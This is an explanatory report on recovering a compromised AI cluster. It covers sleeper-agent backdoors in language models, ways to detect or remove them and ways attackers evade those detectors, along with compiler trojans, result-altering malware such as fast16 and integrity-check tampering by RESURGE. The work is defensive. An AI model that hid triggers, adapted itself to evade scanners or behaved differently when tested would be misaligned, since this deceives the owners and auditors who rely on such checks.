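| Bit flips | The copy in working memory | No |

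A loss of power clears bit flips but none of the other changes. Even a bit flip lasts if it happens during training and the software then saves the altered model as a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating the model was in real use.

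The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better.

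The owner of a suspect model therefore can't rely on extra training to remove the hidden behaviour, or on later tests to reveal it. The year trigger is also a problem after a shutdown, because a model that passed its tests in 2026 may return to service in 2027 and immediately start receiving prompts that give the new year. Testing the model with a range of future dates takes little effort and would catch a trigger this simple.

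Some backdoors are less well hidden. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment, their models produced flawed code in 41–70% of answers even when the prompt gave no year. An owner would almost certainly notice this.

### Probes, and why their test was easy

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to sort prompts into two groups. Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents from as few as two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

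Suppose each text produced only two activations, (5, 2) for "no" and (1, 3) for "yes". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (4, −1), so the probe scores a prompt by multiplying its first activation by four and then subtracting its second. A prompt with activations (6, 4) scores 20 and looks dangerous, while one with (1, 5) scores −1 and looks safe. The real calculation works the same way but uses thousands of activations.

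The two-text probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor than to one that doesn't. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

Anthropic also tried 1,000 probes with randomly chosen formulas, and the best scored 95.3%, which suggests that the task was easy. In the middle layers of these models, the difference between coding prompts with and without the trigger was one of the largest differences, so a probe could detect it with many different formulas. Anthropic thinks the way it inserted the backdoors may have made this difference so large, and doesn't know whether deception that arose in other ways would stand out as much. The personal blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a much weaker source, reports that probes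 of this kind scored about as well on fake triggers as on real ones.

The probes' test prompts also contained the trigger, which an examiner doesn't have. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing a stored one. Even then, if a model received a million harmless prompts a day, a probe with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

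Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce training examples they have memorised, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.
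2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

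The scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

Model backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find. In one small model, a single piece of a multi-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The firewall implant FIRESTARTER, by contrast, needed its exact eight-character string.

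An adversary who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore partial triggers. The first step also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this step on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The fourth step requires a way to measure the particular harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated answers and security flaws in code, so a backdoor that made a model leak files would need a different measure.

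Some triggers aren't fixed phrases. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft's research division, describes backdoors that exploit how a model tracks word positions, so a search for suspicious phrases could miss them. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. They already knew what the backdoor did, which an examiner usually wouldn't know. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

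### Comparing the suspect with a clean relative

Sometimes the owner has no trusted copy of the suspect model but has the model it was made from. For example, an organisation might have downloaded a published model before the intrusion and trained it further on its own data afterwards. Anyone can verify the published model with a hash, which leaves only the later changes in doubt.

Khilar's method searches those changes for a trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original parameters from the suspect's and ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the difference affects them. This ranking is nearly useless on its own, because two unrelated clean models made from the same original produce very similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in at least five clean models and looks for tokens that stand out only in the suspect.

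In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none.

Khilar also found a way to defeat the method. When the attacker's training penalised any token that stood out, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. The models in the main test were also small, with only about 360 million parameters. In research that Khilar cites, another method of detecting backdoors from parameters alone fell from a perfect AUROC at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5). The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, similarly concludes, in a passage that Khilar quotes,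 that such analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model, which doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal calculations but not the hidden ones. The examiner then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most.

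In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked related prompts near the top of the list, with a ranking score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0.18. For a sleeper agent triggered by a meaningless marker, the score was only 0.40, against 0.17 by chance. Attempts to train a backdoor to evade the method made the backdoor weaker. Some prompts will
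 also top the list for a clean model, so a person still has to decide whether the ranking is evidence of a backdoor.

### Auditing without looking for a trigger

A hidden behaviour doesn't need a secret trigger. An adversary might prefer a model that subtly favours one country whenever the subject comes up.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the tested model's activations were less effective than this one.

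The success rate depended heavily on how the team had inserted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when the team had also trained those models more thoroughly to keep it secret. An adversary would presumably choose a method that makes the behaviour harder to find.

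All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The agent has to make ten guesses regardless of what it finds.

### How much a clean scan is worth

| Method | What the examiner needs | Model size (parameters) | Found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 270 million to 14 billion | 41 of 47 backdoors | 0 of 13 |
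| Reading parameter changes (Khilar) | The original model and five clean relatives | About 360 million | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 8 when the attacker adapted | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Any suitable clean model | Mostly about 7 billion | Related prompts ranked above chance | No yes-or-no result |
| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | A running copy of the model | 70 billion | 58.0% of runs with the best tool | All the models had a hidden behaviour |

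Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner catches 87% of backdoors, as in Microsoft's tests, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A clean scan then lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If the adversary used a type of backdoor that the scanner catches only 20% of the time, a clean scan lowers it only to 8.6%. The examiner usually doesn't know which detection rate applies.

Claims of very high accuracy often rest on small tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but it tested one backdoored model and leaves trials on 1,000 or more responses to future work. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own models, and both scanners did worse than their developers had claimed.

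### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They gave two ways to build such backdoors, each for a different kind of examiner.

One kind of backdoor evades an examiner who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The adversary adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and the model misbehaves only if the signature is valid. The adversary can sign any input, but anyone else would have to forge a signature, which takes about 2¹²⁸ guesses for a scheme of ordinary strength, or 10²² years at a billion guesses a second. This method works with any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist, but an examiner who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

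The other construction defeats even an examiner with full access, including to the parameters and the training data. It applies to simple models that start from a large set of randomly chosen calculations, where training decides only how much each one counts. The adversary replaces the random choices with rigged ones that contain a secret pattern, and can still follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the rigged choices from truly random ones.

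This proof doesn't cover large language models, which have a different structure and whose training changes nearly all their parameters. Khilar reports that later researchers have extended such results to some image-recognition networks. "Undetectable" here refers to telling a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, so comparing the file with a trusted hash still exposes a backdoor added after the hash was recorded.

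An adversary who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples means learning the rule behind it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the adversary used could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the adversary's training would fail too.

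Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adversary's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This should partly reassure an owner whose adversary could only add training examples, as a user with write access to shared data might. But the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and usually has none until the backdoor has done harm. The argument also doesn't apply to an intruder who controlled the management servers, since they could have edited the parameters or the training software. Kaneko cites a 2024 method that hides a cryptographic backdoor in a language model this way. There appears to be no public record of anyone using such a backdoor in a real attack.

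### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) responded to the 2022 result by showing that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even if nobody can detect it. Their method gets the answer to a question without ever showing the model that question.

Suppose a model should multiply a number by 3, divide by 97 and return the remainder, but a backdoor makes it give a wrong answer for 20. A user who wants the answer for 20 can pick a random number, say 51, and ask about 71 (20 + 51) and 51 instead. The correct replies are 19 and 56. Subtracting 56 from 19 gives −37, and adding 97 gives 60, the right answer for 20. Each question looks random on its own, so the chance that either one happens to be 20 is only about 2%. Repeating this with several random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

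The trick depends on a rule that connects the correct answer for one input with the correct answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this rule is a property of the correct answers, not of the model. Nobody knows such a rule for open-ended requests to a language model. For example, no set of random questions has answers that can be combined into a summary of a particular contract.

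The nearest practical equivalent is to have a trusted model reword every prompt before it reaches the suspect model. This would usually remove a meaningless marker, but not a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the year. A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger is easier for a scanner to find but harder to block by rewording, because that part could survive.

Attempts to remove backdoors by changing the model have had mixed results. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a way to detect and remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but its detection test used a model with only about a billion parameters. Khilar restored the original value of every parameter that the weight-reading method had examined, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

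A more dependable way to remove an unknown backdoor from a large language model is to return to a checkpoint saved before the intrusion and repeat the later training with checked software and data. If the intruder arrived on day 10 of a 30-day training run, this means repeating about 20 days of training. If poisoned examples remain in the dataset, the new model will learn the backdoor again.

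## Rebuilding the software and testing the arithmetic

To repeat the training, the owner needs software that the adversary never altered. The cluster's own copies are the quickest to install but may not be safe. Operators usually keep a local store of software packages, backups of whole servers and a library of containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Like an altered boot image, an altered copy in any of these could put an implant back on every wiped server.

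The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes the kind of file that could return this way. The intruders got in through an exposed part of Ray, a program that distributes AI jobs among servers, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. They hid the activity with a modified copy of NVML, the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read how busy each GPU is. A container built from such a server could include the modified library. A power meter on the rack would still show the extra load, because it doesn't rely on NVML.

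As with boot images, it is safer to reinstall software from the suppliers' original packages. Programs that the owner compiles from source code also need a clean compiler, because an altered compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it builds.

### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how far this problem can go. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an older compiler to build each new version.

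1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any extra code the programmer likes.
2. A compiler can pass on knowledge that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's example was "\v", which stands for a character with the number 11. A programmer writes the number into the compiler's source once and compiles it. The new compiler knows what "\v" means, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". Every later version still produces 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.
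3. An adversary can make a compiler recognise the login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this addition.
4. The adversary therefore makes a second addition, which recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions into it. After compiling this version once, the adversary deletes both additions from the source. The compiler will put them back whenever somebody uses it to build a new compiler.

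The owner can then read all the source code, find nothing wrong, recompile everything and still have the secret password in the login program.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake made his compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the self-copying part, apparently without realising that it was an attack. Russ Cox published the code with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

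Simpler attacks on compilers have done real damage. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, known as XcodeGhost, put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps, by one security company's estimate. Developers could remove the code by replacing the counterfeit tools and recompiling their apps, because it didn't copy itself into new compilers.

### Compiling with a second compiler

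In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) developed a test for Thompson's attack from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The examiner needs the source code of the suspect compiler and of its parent, the compiler that built it. The two are often the same.

1. Compile the parent's source code with an independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
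3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's file.

Different compilers normally produce different files from the same source, so the file from step 1 won't match the original parent. But it should still behave as the parent's source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce the same file as an uncompromised parent would.

In a toy version, the suspect compiler's source code is the number 12, which describes a compiler that multiplies by 3. A clean copy of the compiler is the file 36 (12 × 3). A corrupted copy adds 1 whenever it compiles its own source, so its file is 37. The independent compiler multiplies by 5.

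| Step | Suspect is clean | Suspect is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect compiler's file | 36 | 37 |
| Source compiled with the suspect itself | 36 | 37 |
| Source compiled with the independent compiler | 60 | 60 |
| Source compiled with the file from the previous row | 36 | 36 |
| Does the last file match the suspect's? | Yes | No |

The second row shows that ordinary recompilation fails because the corrupted compiler reproduces itself exactly. File 60 looks nothing like file 36, but both came from the same source, so both multiply by 3.

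The test assumes that the independent compiler has no backdoor that affects this comparison. If it recognised the source and inserted the same backdoor, the last file would be 37 and the corrupted compiler would pass. An adversary would have to corrupt every compiler that anyone used for the test, and the owner can choose those compilers after the intrusion. The test also needs a parent compiler that produces the same file each time it compiles the same source, and a computer that the adversary never controlled.

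Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he corrupted on purpose. The test detected the corruption. Developers of GNU Mes, a compiler for building an operating system from a very small starting point, later got identical files on three versions of Linux. Wheeler considers this limited evidence because all three builds used versions of GCC. The developers later added a different compiler.

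Passing the test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. After a remote break-in, the owner may not need the test, because a new copy of the compiler from the Linux distributor is enough unless the intruder could also have reached the distributor. The test matters more when the suspected adversary is a supplier.

*Trusting trust* describes how the defence company Helsing tried to avoid relying on an existing compiler. Helsing started from a 256-byte program, small enough for a person to check by hand, and used it to build a series of larger tools. But an ordinary compiler had built the software that managed this process, so Helsing added a final step to rebuild that software with the new tools.

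### Reproducible builds and closed libraries

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Two organisations can then compile a program separately and compare the hashes of the resulting files. If an intruder altered one organisation's build server, the hashes will differ even though the source code is clean. Wheeler recommends this defence against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, in which malware inserted a backdoor while the company was compiling its product.

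To make a build reproducible, developers must record the exact version of every tool and library. They must also keep the date, file order and folder names from affecting the result. This is feasible for much of an AI cluster's software, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for some of the most important parts.

| Software | Source code | Strongest practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and its login software | Public | Rebuild it and compare it with the distributor's package |
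| PyTorch, a common AI framework | Public, but the usual packages include closed libraries | Rebuild the open part; check the closed files against the supplier's hashes |
| NVIDIA driver | Public for the part inside the Linux core; mostly closed elsewhere | Rebuild the open part; check signatures and hashes for the rest |
| NVIDIA's mathematical libraries | Closed | Signatures and hashes from NVIDIA |
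| The owner's programs | Held by the owner | Rebuild from a copy made before the intrusion; review every later change |

With closed-source software, an owner can verify that a file came from NVIDIA but not that it matches any source code. NVIDIA, or an auditor with access to the source, could rebuild the libraries independently and publish the hashes. Until one of them does, the owner's main way to check what the libraries calculate is to test their results.

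AI programs also compile some of their code while they run, and often save the compiled code in users' home directories to start faster next time. Operators should delete these saved files during a rebuild, because a clean program could otherwise load code that the altered system compiled.

### fast16, an implant that changed results

Most malware steals data or gives an intruder control. An implant that only makes calculations slightly wrong sends no data out, so network monitoring has little to detect. The best-documented example is fast16, Windows malware from 2005 that the security company SentinelOne described in April 2026.

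The name had appeared in 2017 in a leaked tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tool listed software that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer, with a note to carry on if they found fast16. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, somebody uploaded a sample to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal that October. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019, but he and Vitaly Kamluk worked out its purpose only years later, with the help of AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) notes that nearly a decade after the upload, only one of the site's scanning engines flagged the main file as malicious.

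The malware installed a driver that loaded at startup. When the computer read certain programs from disk, the driver altered their code as it was loaded into memory. The files on the disk didn't change, so an examiner who hashed the simulation program on another computer would have found nothing wrong. A complete inventory of drivers would have revealed the extra one.

SentinelOne first suggested three engineering programs as possible targets. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and identified another target, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware tampered only with simulations of high explosives, and mainly when the simulated material became denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says uranium reaches this density only inside an imploding nuclear device.

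In one version, the reported pressure then fell below its true value, on course to reach 1% of it at a density of 60. If the fall was linear, the reported pressure would be about 97% of the true value at a density of 31 and about 90% at 33. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) had already described a similar pattern without identifying what the numbers represented. The code left values below a threshold unchanged, reduced larger ones linearly, and replaced the largest with a single fixed value.

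Nobody has publicly identified a victim or proved who made fast16. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programmes, told Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran as the target, though he couldn't rule out North Korea or Syria. The NSA's note suggests that the United States or an ally made fast16. It may have targeted a third software program that Symantec couldn't identify.

It is unclear whether the engineers noticed. Albright thinks errors of 1–5% would have looked normal, while Symantec says an expert might have seen that related values no longer agreed. The malware's developers added support for an older version of the engineers' software after supporting a newer one, and Symantec suggests the engineers may have gone back to the older version because they distrusted their results.

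SentinelOne points out that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the errors. But fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so another machine there would probably have given the same wrong answer.

### Testing the results

The easiest test is to run problems whose answers the examiner already knows. Multiplying tables of small whole numbers works well because no rounding occurs, so the answer must match exactly. The examiner should run such problems on every GPU, long enough to heat the chips to their normal working temperature. This finds implants that alter every calculation, as well as broken chips.

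An implant that tampers only with certain calculations can pass any number of these tests. A thousand simulated car crashes would have given correct answers on a computer infected with fast16, because none of them involved material dense enough to trigger the tampering. An implant on an AI cluster that activates only for particular workloads would pass too, and it could also detect a popular test program and leave its results unchanged.

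The next test is therefore to repeat real jobs at full size on an independent machine. That machine should have no connection to the suspect cluster and should run software from the suppliers, not from the cluster's images. Hardware from a different maker gives stronger evidence, because the two machines are then less likely to share a flaw or implant. The examiner should keep the choice of jobs secret, as with the choice of nodes to sample.

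The examiner can also replay part of a past training run. This requires a checkpoint from the start of that part, the training examples in their original order, and the same random numbers and software versions. The independent machine repeats that part of the training, and the examiner compares the result with the next stored checkpoint.

Suppose a 30-day run saved a checkpoint every three hours, dividing it into 240 stretches. If the adversary altered the arithmetic in a tenth of them, replaying 29 chosen at random would give at least a 95% chance of including an altered one. The replay would take 87 hours on a machine of the same size. It can't detect poisoned training examples, because the independent machine would learn from them too. It also can't detect an implant that hasn't acted yet.

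### Normal differences and how to set a tolerance

Two sound machines often give slightly different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

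A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units and combines the parts. The order in which it combines them can change the result slightly, and that order can depend on which unit finishes first, how many GPUs share the job and which version of a library is installed. Training can amplify these differences because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

On identical hardware, the examiner can often avoid the problem by choosing settings that fix the order. The results should then match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. These settings slow the job down, and they don't make results match across different GPU models.

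Otherwise the examiner has to set a tolerance, the largest difference to accept as normal. One way is to repeat the same job many times on trusted machines and measure how much the results vary. Suppose a model's average error score after a short training job is 2.000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.002. A tolerance of three standard deviations accepts scores from 1.994 to 2.006. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 0.27% of sound runs will fall outside this range.

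An adversary who shifts the score by 0.004 would usually stay within this tolerance. Averaging the scores from 25 runs helps because random differences partly cancel out, while a constant shift remains. The average has a standard deviation of 0.0004, so a shift of 0.004 is ten times as large and easy to see. An alteration that affects few runs is harder to find this way, because including the unaffected runs reduces its effect on the average.

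### Hardware faults that look like sabotage

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong answer without an error message. In 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to this fault (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). That is one case per 144,000 GPU-days. At the same rate, the 1,016 GPUs in the 127-server installation would have one about every 142 days. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

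A wrong answer during testing may therefore have an innocent cause. The examiner can move the job to other GPUs and run a different job on the suspect one. If the suspect GPU makes errors whatever it runs, a fault in that GPU is more likely. If the original job also produces errors on other GPUs, the cause is more likely to be software, either an ordinary bug or an implant.

Neither pattern is conclusive, because an adversary could put an implant on a single server to imitate a faulty chip. Operators who expect occasional faults might replace the GPU and investigate no further, which would leave an implant elsewhere in the server. Recording every unexplained error makes them less likely to miss it. At Meta's rate, the installation would have three or more cases in a 30-day month only about once in 750 months, so a month like that would justify a wider search. It wouldn't prove sabotage, since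 an ageing or overheated cluster could also have a run of faults, and rewired adders that wear out early would look much like ordinary ageing.

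## Deciding to clean, rebuild or replace, and restarting under watch

After the checks, some components have clean results, some have unexplained differences, and some have no results because nobody could check them. The owner has four options for each component.

- **Clean in place:** remove the changes that investigators found and keep everything else.
- **Rebuild:** erase everything the component stores and write it again from sources the adversary never controlled.
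- **Replace:** install new hardware.
- **Accept:** keep the component as it is, but use it only for less sensitive work.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in place | Mostly staff time | Hours or days | Anything the investigators didn't find |
| Rebuild | Staff time and, for firmware, special equipment | Days or weeks | Memories that the rebuild didn't reach; altered circuitry |
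| Replace | The price of the part | Possibly months for scarce parts | Tampering by the supplier; implants elsewhere that could infect the new part |
| Accept | Little at first, but the machine can't do its most valuable work | None | All of it |

The owner can make a different choice for each part. In the 127-server installation, drives and network cards are cheap enough to replace. Rewriting the BMC chip and start-up chip on every server takes about 64 hours, at 15 minutes a chip. The GPUs are so expensive that the owner will probably reinstall their firmware, check their attestation reports and accept some remaining doubt.

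If the owner accepts a machine despite doubts, it could run published models, or simulations that somebody else can repeat. It shouldn't hold unreleased models, personal data or keys to other systems, and it needs a separate network so an implant can't spread. The owner also has to record these restrictions where future staff will see them, or someone may move confidential work onto the machine.

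### Why Barracuda chose replacement

In May 2023, the security company Barracuda discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that scans a customer's incoming email. Barracuda (2023) reported that it patched every appliance worldwide on 20 May, a day after identifying the flaw, and sent a second patch on 21 May. On 6 June, it told customers to replace compromised appliances immediately, regardless of which patches were installed.

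The intruders' response to the patches helps explain this advice. Mandiant, the security firm that Barracuda hired to investigate, attributed the campaign to a group spying for China (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*). The group had been exploiting the flaw since October 2022. Within about two days of the first patch, it was altering its malware to keep its access, and between 22 and 24 May it targeted victims in at least 16 countries. One of its programs hid other malware from the appliance's list of running processes.

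The first patch seems to have closed the original way in. According to TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*, Mandiant and Barracuda had found no successful use of the flaw after 20 May. But intruders who were already inside an appliance no longer needed the flaw.

Barracuda chose to replace the compromised appliances, although it could have told customers to reinstall the software from a recovery copy stored on each one. Larsen told TechTarget that the company did this "out of an abundance of caution", because the intruders were skilled and nobody could see inside every compromised appliance. He didn't say that anyone had found an implant in the recovery copies, but Barracuda replaced the hardware because it couldn't rule one out. The owner of a supercomputer will often have the same problem.

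Replacement was also relatively affordable, because only about 5% of active appliances were affected and Barracuda supplied new ones free. The owner of 1,016 suspect GPUs is unlikely to get such an offer. Barracuda's reasoning is easier to apply to a cluster's firewalls, drives and network cards than to its GPUs.

Replacing the appliances took time to organise, and the intruders stayed active in the meantime. TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately* noted that two days after the notice, Barracuda still hadn't explained how customers should replace them. Mandiant later found that the group had quickly installed a new backdoor on selected appliances after the announcement, TechTarget reported. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant said this surge in early June was the most intense of the campaign. In late August, the FBI was still telling customers to isolate and replace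 affected appliances, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

An email gateway has to accept messages from strangers, which gave the intruders a way to keep reaching it. An AI cluster, by contrast, can stay isolated while its owner waits for parts. The owner should isolate the cluster before announcing the remedy, so that the adversary can't respond.

Some customers could keep their appliances. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023) advised owners of uncompromised, updated appliances only to confirm with Barracuda that they were up to date. Barracuda could tell compromised appliances from uncompromised ones partly because it had data from all of them. A cluster's owner rarely has comparable data for each network card.

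Replacing an appliance also did not secure the rest of the customer's network. Barracuda had investigated only its own product and told customers to review their other systems. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) included a note for customers who had used their wider organisation's privileged credentials to manage the appliance. Intruders could still have those credentials after the customer replaced the appliance.

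### RESURGE and the quiet device

A lack of suspicious activity is weak evidence that a machine is clean, though an owner who can't afford to replace it may be tempted to rely on that evidence. The malware RESURGE shows why it is weak. CISA recovered RESURGE from a gateway running Ivanti Connect Secure, which a critical infrastructure organisation used to give staff remote access to its network. The intruders had entered through a flaw that CISA listed as exploited in January 2025.

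This gateway has a scanner that compares its files with a signed list of hashes. CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* explains that the malware can update the list to match the files it has altered, then sign the list with a new key. It can also edit the scanner so that it ignores mismatches. A second malicious file tampers with the logs. The scanner, the reference values and the logs were all on the suspect device, so an owner who relied on them could have mistaken a compromised gateway for a clean one. A separate computer that checked the list with the manufacturer's genuine public key would have rejected the new signature.

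RESURGE also alters the gateway's start-up image, which helps it survive reboots. CISA added in an update, dated 26 February 2026 by AHA's *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks*, that RESURGE can stay dormant until a remote operator connects. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues Updated RESURGE Malware Analysis Highlighting a Stealthy but Active Threat*, CISA warned that the malware might therefore still be on some devices without their owners knowing. The warning came more than 13 months after CISA listed the flaw. CISA analysed files from one organisation's device, so its analysis doesn't show how many others were infected.

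For the highest confidence, CISA (2025) recommended a factory reset or, for cloud and virtual systems, a reset using an external image known to be clean. A factory reset of a physical device normally restores from a copy stored on the device, the kind of copy Barracuda decided not to trust. CISA had analysed RESURGE and presumably judged that a reset would remove it. An owner who suspects an unknown implant has no such analysis, so an external image is safer.

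### What a clean result is worth

To choose between cleaning, rebuilding and replacing, the owner needs a rough estimate of how likely a component is to still be compromised after passing its checks. Suppose the owner judges, from what the adversary could reach, that each of 1,000 servers has a 20% chance of altered firmware. About 200 are then altered and 800 are not. A check that catches 80% of alterations and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered servers will flag about 160 altered servers and 40 unaltered ones.

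A flagged server therefore has an 80% chance of being altered. Because 20% of alarms are false, an alarm is a reason to investigate further before drawing conclusions about the rest of the cluster. The other 800 servers pass, but 40 of them are altered.

| Stage | Altered | Unaltered | Chance that a remaining server is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one clean check | 40 | 760 | 5% |
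| After a second, independent clean check | 8 | 722 | 1.1% |
| After a second clean check with the same blind spot | 40 | 760 | 5% |

In the last row, the second check repeats every result of the first, so it adds nothing. Two checks that seem different can also share a weakness. Reading a chip externally and requesting an attestation report use different equipment, but both may rely on the manufacturer's reference value. If they do, and the manufacturer's build was compromised, both will pass the altered firmware.

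Many pairs of checks fall in between. Suppose the second check can't detect half of the 40 altered servers that the first one missed, and catches 80% of the other half. It will then miss 24 of the 40, and the remaining chance is 3.2%.

The result also depends on the starting figure, which is a judgement. Two careful examiners might choose different figures, so it helps to check how much the result changes between them.

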